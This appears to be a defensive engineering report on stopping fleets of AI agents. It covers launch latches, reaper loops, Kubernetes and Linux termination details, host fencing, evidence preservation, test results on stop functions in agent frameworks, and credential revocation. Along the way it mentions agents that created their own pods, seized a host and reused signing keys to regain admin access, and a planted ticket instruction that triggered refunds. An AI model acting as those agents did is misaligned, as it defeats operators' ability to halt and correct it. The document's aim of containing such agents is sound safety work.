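A latch works only if every start goes through it. Khan's gate depends on a similar condition, which computer-security engineers call complete mediation. Every path that can cause an effect must go through the gate, and Khan claims no protection for paths that don't. A latch must cover every path that can start a container, including several that bypass the queue.

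Retries are the most likely source of trouble. The harness that Joshi examined counts a stop as a failure if it arrives while the software is waiting to retry. Software that retries failures could then restart a run that was deliberately stopped. A stopped run therefore needs its own status, and a retry must keep the original job's epoch. If each retry received a new epoch at admission, old jobs would start again as soon as an operator cleared the latch.

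Durable-execution software doesn't remove the need for this check. Khan tested Temporal, a widely used product of this type, and found that it prevents an effect from happening twice when a run resumes but doesn't stop parallel actions during a pause. Khan's external gate worked with Temporal unchanged.

A human approval can also start old work. Joshi found that if an approval request was still on the screen after a stop, clicking "Allow" ran the step. Withdrawing open requests when the latch trips solves this, and attaching the epoch to each request catches any that remain.

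Scheduled jobs create new work with a current epoch, so checking the epoch alone does not block them after the latch opens. Some schedulers also run the jobs they missed, so an hourly job could start six times in a row after a six-hour stop. The Machinery Regulation allows an automatic restart only where it doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The cautious equivalent is to leave schedules off when the latch opens and let the operator turn them on one at a time.

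An autoscaler adds copies of a service when demand rises, and setting the latch can trigger it because the queue grows. Extra launchers are harmless if each one starts up blocking all runs until it has read the latch. But if the autoscaler starts agents directly, it must go through the launch check like any other launcher.

Monitoring software can start work when something else stops. *Safe AI Evaluation* gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent, and recommends disabling that task before stopping the agent. An operator needs a list of such programs before an incident.

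Engineers can also bypass the scheduler's checks by logging in to a host and starting a container by hand, so the host itself has to reject containers that lack a valid launch record. Exceptions are risky even for emergency repairs, the usual argument for them, because an engineer who restarts an agent by hand during a stop may not know why someone else stopped it.

### Where to enforce the stop

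An operator can enforce a latch at several points, and each blocks something different.

| Enforcement point | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag inside a process | Actions that pass through that process | Other processes and hosts |
| Scheduler | Queued jobs, and retries that go through the queue | Containers that people or other services start directly |
| Model gateway (a service between agents and models) | Requests to the models behind it | Scripts that are already running, and models that agents reach by another route |
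| Identity provider (a service that issues credentials) | New credentials, so a new run cannot log in to services | Credentials issued earlier, and services that accept other keys |
| Host | Every container start on that machine, including manual ones | Machines without the control |
| Network | Connections across the blocked boundary | Computation and effects inside the boundary |

A latch can prevent a container from starting only if it is enforced at the scheduler or the host. If it is enforced at the model gateway, the identity provider or the network, a new container may still start and run its set-up scripts, although it can't do much afterwards. In the running example, the best arrangement is to check the latch in the scheduler and on each of the three hosts. A block at the model gateway is a good backup because it can fail only for reasons that don't affect those checks, such as an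 agent having access to a second model.

Often no single organisation controls all of these points. Perez argues that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. A laboratory that runs its own models on its own machines controls more of these points than most organisations do. A company that rents both its models and its computers can control its own scheduler, but it depends on suppliers for part of the rest and should find out in advance what they can block.

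### Two commercial products

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works at the model gateway. According to the product's documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, each agent presents a signed token with its identity, and the switch compares that identity, character by character, with a list of blocked agents. The switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. Customers have to apply it separately to each model proxy, the endpoint through which agents reach a model, and agents on the list can still get through any proxy without it.

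Another MuleSoft function flags suspicious agents, but it blocks an agent only after a person reviews the case and chooses to quarantine it. The block holds until someone restores access, so the function works as a latch for a single agent, but not for a fleet, because an identity that isn't on the list can still get through. Restoring access also returns the agent to service, whereas the machine rules make these separate steps.

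The documentation describes quarantine as stopping the agent from acting, but a block on model access can't guarantee that. In its marketing, MuleSoft also claims that an operator can halt one agent and leave everything else running, and that the log of each action is tamper-evident. The first claim is plausible for a block on one identity, if no other agent depends on the blocked one. Neither claim is the result of an outside test.

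CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on November 3, 2026, for customers of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents, as reported in The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. According to CrowdStrike's press release, an authorised administrator can use the switch to end the running agent, cut off its access to the company network, and keep it from launching again on a chosen host or group of hosts, which is the action closest to a latch.

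Not all of this was ready at launch. According to the press release, the product stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", which is the computer where the agent runs. DQ Channels, a trade publication, also describes termination on the endpoint as planned. On its website, CrowdStrike (2026) describes the launch more modestly, as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for coordinated containment. The gateway stop is therefore the function most likely to be available. The company gave no separate date for the relaunch block or the network cut-off, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration of both.

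The relaunch block may not cover agents that run in containers. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026) and NAND Research's *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* (2026) both describe a product for agents on Windows and macOS computers, whereas container fleets mostly run on Linux. The block may suit a company whose employees use agents on their laptops, but that doesn't show that it would work on the three hosts in the running example.

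The public evidence for CrowdStrike's switch is the company's statements, a customer's endorsement in the press release and news reports based on them. None of it measures how many agents start after the switch is tripped, or how long the block takes to reach every host. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, exaggerated when he said that companies building agents "never had the off button, and now they do", since TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI.

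Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga makes a more basic criticism in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, arguing that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. OpenAI's responders had this problem on July 19. To use a switch that stops one agent at a time, an operator must know which agent to stop, but they can trip a latch for the whole fleet while still searching for the source.

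## How are running containers found and terminated?

In the running example, a latch keeps the 25 queued jobs from starting, but the 60 containers already running still make about six external writes a second in total. The reaper has to terminate these containers. A single command that stops every container on a list is not enough, because the list is out of date by the time the command finishes.

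### The reaper loop

A reaper lists the running containers, compares them with the containers that may run, terminates the difference and lists again. In pseudocode:

```
reap():
    if latch.state != STOPPED: refuse
    repeat every second:
        found = containers that the hosts report
              + containers in the control plane's records
        extra = found - allowed
        terminate everything in extra
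    until extra is empty
          and every host has answered or is powered off
          and the latch delay has passed
          and no recorded launch is still starting
```

The first line sets the latch because new runs keep starting until it is set. Without the latch, if the reaper takes 30 seconds to clear the fleet, the scheduler launches 15 more runs in that time, and each has some time to act.

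Comparing running containers with a list of permitted ones is safer than using a list of known bad runs, which would miss anything that nobody recorded, such as the pods that OpenAI's models created for themselves in July. After a fleet-wide trip, the permitted list contains only the operator's own services, such as logging and monitoring. After a narrower trip, it also contains the runs outside the scope of the stop. The reaper terminates any container that it can't match with a launch record. It will sometimes kill an engineer's harmless experiment, but that is much less serious than leaving an unknown agent running.

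The loop should continue at a slower pace while the latch holds, in case someone starts a container by hand. If a similar container keeps reappearing, something outside the control plane is probably launching it, and killing each copy won't solve the problem. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance of October 2026 recommends that operators map and restrict such "persistence" mechanisms in advance, including malicious code that relaunches itself.

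### Listing from the hosts as well as the control plane

The control plane's records can be wrong about what is running. Kubernetes keeps these records in the API server. On each host (a "node" in Kubernetes), a program called the kubelet starts and stops containers and reports their status. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the kubelet checks its containers in a polling loop, so the recorded status can lag slightly. This lag only delays the reaper by about one pass.

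A lost connection causes a more serious error. When a node dies or loses contact with the rest of the cluster, Kubernetes sets the phase of all its Pods to "Failed", which normally means that every container in them has terminated. But if only the connection has failed, the containers may still be running. Containers also keep running when the kubelet stops or restarts, so a host with no working kubelet may still have running containers.

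The status "Terminating" is also easy to misread. Katz (2024) called it a "fake status" in a conference talk, because Kubernetes displays it whenever a Pod's record contains a deletion time. It means that someone has requested the deletion, but the processes may not have received any signal yet.

The Linux kernel on each host provides better evidence of whether a container has stopped. It manages processes in control groups (cgroups), and a container's processes normally share one. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes a file that lists the processes in each group, and a flag called "populated" that is 1 while the group or any group beneath it contains a live process. The kernel sends a notification when the flag changes, so a reaper on the host can detect immediately that the last process has gone, without relying on the agent or its harness.

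The reaper, the process that terminates containers, should treat a container as running if it appears in either the control plane's records or the host's list of containers. The control plane may have recorded a launch before the host has created the container, and it may have no record of a container that an engineer started by logging in to the host.

This assumes that the host's responses are reliable. Agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's hosts on July 19, and software on a host under their control could return false information. The operator should treat such a host like one that doesn't respond.

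### Signals and grace periods

Linux stops processes with signals. SIGTERM is a request to exit, which a program can handle by saving its work or can ignore. SIGKILL ends the process immediately, and no program can block it. Container software normally sends SIGTERM, waits a grace period, and then sends SIGKILL to any process still running. By default, Docker waits 10 seconds for a Linux container and Kubernetes waits 30.

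The wait can be longer than these defaults suggest:

- Docker waits indefinitely if the timeout is -1, and whoever creates a container can set its default timeout.
- A Kubernetes Pod can have a preStop hook, a command that runs inside the container before SIGTERM. If the hook is still running when the grace period ends, the kubelet requests 2 more seconds.
- If the kubelet or the container software restarts during the wait, Kubernetes starts again with the full grace period.

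A reaper should set its own grace period in every request. Katz notes that in Kubernetes, the value in the delete command overrides the one in the Pod's settings.

SIGTERM goes only to the container's main process, which is process 1 inside the container. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, process 1 receives SIGTERM from the host only if its program has set up a handler for it. Without a handler, the container keeps working at full speed through the grace period of 10 or 30 seconds, until the host sends SIGKILL, which is always delivered.

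A container usually has its own process namespace, a private set of process numbers. When process 1 in that namespace ends, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in it, and a process can't move from its namespace into the host's. This guarantee is much stronger than any a harness can give. Killing a shared container would have ended the command that outlived its stop in Joshi's trials.

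Child processes in a container get no grace period of their own. If process 1 exits as soon as it receives SIGTERM, the kernel immediately kills its children, even if one of them is halfway through writing a file. The children can finish their work only if process 1 waits for them before it exits.

### Killing or freezing a whole control group

A reaper on the host can also write a 1 to a control group's `cgroup.kill` file, which makes the kernel send SIGKILL to every process in that group and all groups beneath it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this correctly handles processes that are creating children at that moment, and processes can't escape by moving to another group.

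A script that reads the list of processes and kills them one at a time can miss a child process that starts just after it has read the list. This is the same race that lets a late launch escape the latch, but inside a single container. The script can also kill the wrong process if the kernel has given a finished process's number to a new one.

The kernel can also freeze a group, which pauses all its processes until someone unfreezes them. Freezing may take a moment, and a flag called "frozen" changes to 1 when it is complete. SIGKILL still works on frozen processes, so a reaper can freeze a container first and kill it later.

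Neither command affects processes outside the group. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that containers sharing a kernel don't isolate processes reliably, since one kernel flaw may be enough for a process to escape. If a process may have escaped, the operator has to stop the whole virtual machine or host, and iximiuz Labs recommends rebuilding any compromised part of the infrastructure. If each harness has its own virtual machine, as at CrowdStrike, stopping one needn't interrupt other runs.

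### Controllers that replace what the reaper removes

In Kubernetes, killing a container on the host may only restart it. The kubelet restarts containers according to the Pod's restart policy, which defaults to "Always". The first restart is immediate, and later ones are delayed by 10, 20, 40 seconds and so on, up to 5 minutes. A policy of "Never" is better for agents, but Kubernetes can still lose track of a container's state and run it again. The reaper therefore has to delete the Pod as well.

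Deleting the Pod isn't enough either if a controller manages it. Besides Jobs, Kubernetes has controllers such as ReplicaSets and StatefulSets, which keep a set number of Pods running. A ReplicaSet stops counting a Pod once the Pod starts shutting down, so the replacement can start while the old Pod still has its whole grace period left. If ReplicaSets managed the 60 containers in the running example, an operator who deleted only the Pods could briefly have up to 120 containers, provided the hosts had room.

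The reaper should work from the top down:

1. Suspend each Job, and set the desired number of Pods to zero for the other controllers.
2. Delete the Pods, with an explicit grace period.
3. Check the control groups on every host and kill any that still contain processes.

Deleting the controller also works, because this deletes its Pods by default. Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, the manual for the standard deletion command, describes an "orphan" option that leaves the Pods in place. The command can select Pods by label, but this misses any agent Pod that lacks the label, which is another reason to finish by checking the hosts.

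If the API server is down during an incident, the reaper has to work from the hosts alone. It can first stop the kubelet, which leaves the containers running but prevents the kubelet from restarting them, and then kill the containers' control groups. When the kubelet starts again, it will try to restore the Pods in its records, so operators should keep it off until they have suspended the Jobs and scaled the other controllers to zero.

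### Timing the sweep

Suppose a container in the running example takes 8 seconds to start and isn't listed as running until it has started. The scheduler launches one every 2 seconds, so four are still starting when someone trips the switch. A reaper that sweeps only once would kill the 60 it can find and miss these four, which would then together make 24 external writes a minute.

If the latch is polled every 5 seconds, the last launch can come almost 5 seconds after the trip, and its container appears 8 seconds later. New containers can therefore appear for almost 13 seconds after the trip. If the last one ignores SIGTERM, it keeps running through a 30-second grace period, until almost 43 seconds after the trip.

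| Time after the trip | What happens in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 containers are running and four are starting; the reaper sends the first SIGTERM signals |
| Up to 5 seconds | Launchers with an out-of-date reading start two or three more |
| Up to 8 seconds | The four that were starting appear |
| 30 seconds | SIGKILL ends the original 60 |
| Up to 13 seconds | The last late container appears and receives SIGTERM |
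| Up to 43 seconds | SIGKILL ends the last late container |

In general, the worst-case delay is the sum of the latch delay, the start-up time and the grace period, plus the interval between sweeps if it is long enough to matter. Sweeping every 5 seconds, for instance, could raise the total from 43 seconds to 48. A kubelet restart just before the last grace period ends would add 30 seconds to the original 43.

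Shortening the grace period helps most. If every container ignores SIGTERM for 30 seconds, the original 60 make 180 more external writes and up to seven that start late make another 21, for a total of 201. With a grace period of 1 second, the worst case falls to 14 seconds and the total to about seven writes. Checking the latch at each launch instead of polling would cut the worst case by another 5 seconds.

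A fast reaper can stop too early, though. With a 1-second grace period, it may kill all 60 containers and find an empty list just before the first of the four late ones appears. An operator without launch records should keep the reaper sweeping for at least 13 seconds after the trip, even if it finds nothing. Launch records are more reliable than a fixed time because start-up times vary. For example, a host may first have to download the container's image, which can take much longer than 8 seconds.

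### Hosts that do not answer

The calculation above assumes the reaper can reach every host. Suppose one of the three hosts, with 20 containers, loses its connection to the control plane but can still reach the customer database. Its containers never receive the stop command and continue to make 120 external writes a minute.

By default, Kubernetes waits 300 seconds before it starts to remove Pods from an unreachable node, which allows 600 writes in the example. Removal at that point only changes the records. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, the Pods enter the "Terminating" or "Unknown" state and stay there until the kubelet responds, the node's record is deleted, or a user force-deletes the Pods.

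A forced deletion removes the Pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the processes have ended. On a reachable node, the kubelet normally kills them shortly afterwards, but on an unreachable one they may keep running. Linux Handbook's *How to Delete Pods in Kubernetes* shows that the command prints a warning that the resource may keep running indefinitely. This is particularly bad for a kill switch, because the agent can still be working after its Pod has disappeared from the control plane's list. With a StatefulSet, the controller can also start a second copy under the same name.

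Forced deletion is the wrong way to stop an agent when its node is merely unreachable, because the node may still be running normally. *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (2025) describes a Pod serving a Llama language model that would not terminate because its node was unreachable, and recommends forced deletion as safe once the user has confirmed this. That may be acceptable for cleaning up a model server. Kubernetes has a stricter standard and treats a node as dead only in cases such as a loss of power or a permanent loss of network connection.

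To be certain, the operator has to fence the host, which means isolating it so that nothing running on it can affect other systems. The surest method is to turn off the power by a route that doesn't depend on the host's own software, such as the server's separate management controller or the cloud provider's console. The operator should then confirm the power state by the same route, because a host that doesn't answer network requests may still have power.

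The operator should clean up the records only after confirming that the node is off. Kubernetes has an "out-of-service" mark that makes it force-delete the Pods on a node and detach their storage, but the mark doesn't turn anything off. Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* requires users to verify first that the node is shut down or powered off, and not restarting. The same check applies whether someone shut the node down on purpose or the hardware failed, according to Kubernetes (2022).

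Blocking the host's network connections is a weaker form of fencing. It stops the agents from affecting other systems and preserves the contents of memory, but they keep running and will resume their work if someone reconnects the host. It is useful as a first step when powering off would take longer or destroy evidence.

Hosts can also stop their own containers. CrowdStrike sets a maximum duration for each run. A similar rule could make each host kill its containers after failing to read the latch for 30 seconds, which would limit the 20 unreachable containers to 60 writes. But a short network fault would then destroy healthy runs, whereas a launcher that fails closed only delays them. The rule makes sense for agents that can do serious damage in a few minutes, but probably not for those that only summarise documents.

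### Keeping evidence while stopping

Killing a container erases its memory, which may include the agent's latest exchanges with the model and the commands it was running. Deleting a Kubernetes Pod also destroys any storage with the same lifetime as the Pod. The Vanguard USA reports that the US guidance calls for operators to preserve model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as an investigation needs them. According to the French news report *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, published by Clubic, the guidance also calls for automatic termination of the agent involved. An automatic stop that simply deletes the Pod would terminate the agent but destroy parts of the deployment environment that an investigation may need.

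Evidence is harder to replace with AI systems than with ordinary software. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May noted that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident later.

A graceful shutdown preserves finished work and logs, but not memory. Kubernetes stops helper containers (sidecars) only after the main container has ended, if the grace period allows, so a sidecar that forwards logs can still send the last lines. A graceful shutdown suits planned maintenance or a run that is spending too much, especially if an interrupted write could damage a database. It is a poor choice when agents may be working against the operator, because SIGTERM gives them notice and the preStop hook runs inside a container whose files they may have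 changed.

Killing containers immediately is right when the agents are causing harm and the operator can't wait to find out why. In Kubernetes, a grace period of 1 second is better than 0, because 0 requires a forced deletion, which doesn't wait for the kubelet to confirm that the processes have ended. Memory is lost either way, so the investigation depends on logs stored elsewhere. CrowdStrike, for example, keeps its log of network events and blocked actions outside the sandbox, where the agent can't modify it.

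Freezing first stops the agents about as quickly as killing them and preserves both memory and disk. The operator can then copy what investigators need and send SIGKILL. This is the best choice when the agents' behaviour is unexplained and the host is still trustworthy, but it has several complications:

- A frozen container has not ended, and anyone with enough access to the host can resume it. The system remains in the reaping state until the reaper has killed it.
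- A frozen container can't answer health checks. If a Pod has a liveness probe, which tests whether a container is still working, the kubelet will eventually kill the container and may restart it. Stopping the kubelet before the freeze avoids this.
- If a Pod's deletion hasn't succeeded after 6 minutes and the node is unhealthy, Kubernetes by default detaches its storage by force, which can corrupt data. Operators who plan to freeze containers for longer should turn this off beforehand.
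- Copies of memory may contain working credentials, so they need the same protection as the credentials themselves.

If an agent may have escaped its container, a snapshot of the virtual machine is better, because it also captures processes outside the container and the state of the guest kernel. Powering off a physical host preserves only its disks. None of these methods preserves the model if it runs on other machines, as it usually does, so operators have to keep the weights and the record of requests to the model separately.

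| Method | When the last container stops acting in the running example | What survives | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful shutdown, 30 seconds | Up to 43 seconds | Finished writes and logs | Planned stops of runs that the operator trusts |
| Killing after 1 second | Up to 14 seconds | Logs stored outside the container | Harm in progress |
| Freezing, copying, then killing | About 13 seconds, although the processes end later | Memory, disk and logs | Unexplained behaviour on a trustworthy host |
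| Snapshot of the virtual machine, then power-off | Depends on the size of the machine | Memory and disk of the whole machine | A possible escape from the container |
| Power-off without a snapshot | As soon as the power is off | Disk only | An unreachable or compromised host |

An operator can combine these methods, since freezing a container is quick but copying it may be slow. If each of the 60 containers uses 4 gigabytes of memory, a full copy is 240 gigabytes. The reaper could freeze all 60, keep the few that triggered the alert and a small sample of the others, and kill the rest at once. If a host hasn't confirmed the freeze within a couple of seconds, the reaper should kill its containers without waiting for copies, because each second of delay allows more external writes.

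## What can continue after the containers are gone?

Once the reaper has killed the last container, the runs are no longer computing on the operator's hosts, but they may have left work, instructions and permissions with other systems that keep operating. In the running example, if each write takes half a second to reach the customer database and complete, about three are in transit at any moment. The database will carry them out even if every container disappears at once.

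| What remains | Example | How the operator deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| A request already sent | A database write in transit | Wait for it to finish, then look up the result at the receiving service |
| Delegated work | A task that another company's agent has accepted | Cancel it there and confirm that it has ended |
| A scheduled task | A mailing to customers due at 06:00 | Disable the schedule |
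| A job that starts when a regular signal stops | A recovery script that takes over when an agent goes silent | Disable it before stopping the agent |
| Saved instructions | A note in shared memory with directions for later agents | Set it aside for review |
| An unexpired credential | A database token that a helper has copied | Revoke it and block its renewal |
| A completed effect | A sent e-mail or a captured payment | Correct it if possible, and inform the people affected |

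A request in transit usually ends within seconds, but a scheduled task can wait for weeks. Saved instructions are the easiest to overlook because they aren't running. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that shared memory and changed configurations can affect other agents and services long after the original run ends.

### Four promises that a stop function should keep

Some leftover work comes from the frameworks that developers use to build agents. These frameworks have functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run, and Khan tested whether the functions really prevent effects. The tests measure four clauses:

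- **B1, approval:** no effect subject to the pause executes between the pause and the person's decision.
- **B2, rejection:** a rejected effect never executes.
- **B3, resumption:** each effect executes at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller has seen the stop, no further effect of the run occurs.

No framework formally promises all of this. Khan infers the clauses from the functions' names, their documentation and advice to developers, so a failure means that a framework doesn't behave as operators expect, not necessarily that it has a bug.

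The tests covered six open-source frameworks. Each test was a minimal program with a fixed script in place of the language model, which removed the randomness of a model's behaviour. The program wrote a line to a log at the moment an effect would have happened. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments. The tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

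| Failure | Clauses | Where it occurred | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling leak | B1, B2 | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI has no approval step before an action, so the test does not apply |
| Double execution on replay | B3 | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
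| Cancellation orphan | B4 | All six | Three of the Python frameworks avoided it for tools that they could interrupt |
| Timeout zombie | B4 | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK; CrewAI failed differently |

A **sibling leak** happens when a framework pauses one action but lets a parallel one continue. Suppose an agent plans to issue a refund and e-mail the customer in the same step, and the refund needs approval. The framework holds the refund, but the e-mail goes out while the operator is still reading the request. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer will already have received an e-mail about it.

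Rejecting an action sooner doesn't help. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection, and the framework had carried it out before returning control to anyone who could reject it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval request executed during the pause. All 363 effects that came after the approval on its own path waited for the decision, as did 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps. For LangGraph, at least, a developer can prevent such early execution by placing every consequential action after an approval on the same path.

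**Double execution on replay** happens when a framework resumes a step from its beginning. For example, a step might charge a customer's card and then request approval for the delivery. After the approval, LangGraph reruns the whole step and charges the card again. The three frameworks that passed this test record completed work and don't repeat it.

This failure matters for kill switches because killing a container affects the framework in the same way as a crash. Khan reported a related fault to LangGraph's developers, where a crash while the framework was saving its state caused effects to repeat on some machines but not others. Several other developers reproduced the repetition. An operator who resumes stopped runs from saved state may therefore repeat writes that had already succeeded.

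A **cancellation orphan** is an action that continues after the run that started it has ended. Suppose an operator cancels a run while one of its tools is sending an invoice on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. The framework reports the cancellation, but the thread finishes and the invoice goes out. A LlamaIndex user reported a similar case in which a workflow handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

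A **timeout zombie** is the same problem with a deadline. For example, a database update with a 30-second limit may take effect 5 seconds after the caller receives a timeout error. A caller that treats the error as proof of failure may send the update again. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids this by not allowing timeouts on tools it can't interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the work has finished and taken effect, so the report is accurate but the deadline is useless.

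The reaper stops orphaned and zombie worker threads by killing the container they run in. It doesn't stop a tool that runs on a separate server. An operator who relies only on a framework's cancel function has no protection against either the leftover threads or the remote tool.

### How often live models cause the leak

Khan measured the sibling leak by giving four real models three tasks that tended to produce several tool calls at once. Each model attempted each task 100 times in LangGraph, with prepared tool results in place of real services. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action executed while the run was waiting for approval.

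| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 |

The consequential action leaked every time a model requested it together with another call. This is not very surprising, because the test workflow put the approval request and the action on separate branches, and earlier tests had shown how LangGraph handles that arrangement. The frequency of such requests is more informative. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o made them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. These models are older than the ones OpenAI had to stop in 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

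The results were different on ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made their changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o made two or more changes in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

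Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on any caution in the model. When Khan chose tasks that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common in τ-bench, where 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. Hostile text can also lead a model to request several actions at once. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 of 100 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

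There is less evidence from deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but none describes an action that executed while someone was deciding whether to allow it. The sibling leak is a demonstrated weakness, but no accident from it has been documented so far, perhaps because people didn't notice the leak or blamed the tool.

### A gate outside the framework

SoundGate, the gate that Khan built to admit or refuse every effect, identifies each one by its run and a key, such as "refund" plus an order number. It checks in this order:

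1. If an operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The gate checks for cancellation first so that a late approval can't release an effect from a stopped run. Tripping the kill switch should therefore also cancel every affected run at the gate. A tool left running on another server may then keep computing, but the gate refuses its write. The duplicate check depends on each retry using the same key as the first attempt. If the software creates a new key each time, the gate can't recognise a repeated payment.

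With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. In 20 customer-service episodes, the gate also released all 20 legitimate writes submitted to it.

The delay of about 1 millisecond per write grows when the gate must survive a crash. With durable storage, a single client waited about 10 milliseconds per effect and completed 124 admissions a second. The figure of about 12,000 a second required 128 clients working at once, which let the gate save many decisions together. When Khan ran three copies of the gate with a simulated network round trip of 10 milliseconds, each admission took about 21 milliseconds. Any of these setups is adequate for the running example's six writes a second.

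The gate's effect on availability is a bigger drawback than its effect on speed. If the gate fails, every running agent can no longer cause effects, because a tool that can't reach the gate must not proceed, whereas a latch store failure only delays new launches. Stopping tools when the gate is down is sensible for payments, but an operator may not want it for routine logging.

The guarantee also requires complete mediation, meaning that every tool that can cause an effect must go through the gate. Connecting one tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but someone has to find all of them, and a single forgotten tool bypasses the gate without warning. Khan addresses this with a network rule in the Linux kernel that blocks a tool from reaching anything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error and the developer notices. The rule doesn't cover files shared with other programs or communication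 between processes on the same machine, which need separate restrictions.

Khan's paper is a single-author preprint, and Khan designed both the tests and the repair. Formal checks and randomised tests found two bugs in the gate's logic that ordinary testing had missed, which is a good reason to take the checking seriously but also to want outside tests. The framework failures are better supported than the gate, because short programs can reproduce them and some match reports from other users.

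### Credentials that outlive the run

A credential copied outside a container remains usable after the container is gone. How long it remains usable depends on what the receiving service checks. Some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. Others check with the issuer that the token is still valid, every time or at intervals.

Suppose a helper on another company's server has a copy of a database token and writes to the database once every 10 seconds. The agent system revokes the token immediately after issuing it.

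| What the database checks | Longest use after revocation | Writes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, with a one-hour token | 60 minutes | 360 |
| Expiry only, with a five-minute token | 5 minutes | 30 |
| The issuer's answer, stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| The issuer's answer at every use | Almost none | 0, apart from any in transit |

Short-lived tokens expire even when a service can't check whether they've been revoked, but healthy runs have to keep renewing them. With five-minute tokens, the 60 runs in the example need 12 renewals a minute, which is a trivial load. However, if the issuer is unavailable for more than five minutes, every healthy run loses access too.

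*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), notes that long tasks can outlive their first access token and therefore need a secure way to obtain another. Software often does this with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. If the operator revokes the access token but leaves the refresh token valid, the helper can get a replacement.

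As with containers, the operator should first stop the issuer from granting anything new to the affected runs, then revoke the refresh tokens, and then the access tokens. The operator should also replace any keys that can sign new tokens, since OpenAI's agents used such keys to regain administrator access in July.

Sub-agents make this harder because they may hold their own credentials. South describes recursive delegation, in which agents pass authority to further agents, as an open problem, with no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step. Revoking the parent's token may leave the sub-agents' tokens valid. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the parent's token may also have authorised a stored job or a prepared payment that can go through without another token check.

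### Quiescence across a delegation tree

Zhu and Wang define quiescence separately for each source of authority, which they call a root, such as a team's permission for an agent to process refunds. Stopping everything under a root begins with a cut, a durable record that retires the root's current epoch and prevents anyone from issuing new authority under it. Each service where effects happen then installs a fence, which refuses any later effect that relies on the retired epoch.

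The root is quiescent when every such service has its fence and the operator can account for everything that came before. That includes each effect accepted between the cut and the fence, each message still travelling between services, and each task or credential that depended on the old authority. A process may still be computing at that point, but it can't use the retired authority to cause an effect.

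This small tree shows why the definition needs so many parts. The invoice worker belongs to another company and serves two teams.

```
Grant A (refunds team), epoch 7
└── Planner, in one of the operator's containers
    ├── Helper, in the same container
    ├── Queued message to the payment service: refund order 512
    └── Invoice worker, at another company
        ├── Database credential, valid for 40 more minutes
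        └── Invoice job that either grant A or grant B would permit

Grant B (finance team), epoch 3
└── The same invoice worker
```

The operator trips the switch for grant A, and the reaper kills the planner's container within a second. The helper dies with it.

| Time after the trip | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds before | The planner puts the refund message in the queue | The message exists before the cut, so the operator must trace it |
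| 0 seconds | The cut moves grant A from epoch 7 to 8 | Nobody can issue new authority under epoch 7 |
| 3 seconds | The payment service installs its fence | It will refuse payments that rely on epoch 7 |
| 5 seconds | The worker uses its credential to write to the database | The database has no fence yet and accepts the write, which goes on the list of completed effects |
| 8 seconds | The database installs its fence | It will refuse writes that rely on epoch 7 |
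| 12 seconds | The worker tries another write | The database refuses it, although the credential has not expired |
| 20 seconds | The payment service takes the refund message from the queue | The service refuses it, and the operator can close the entry |
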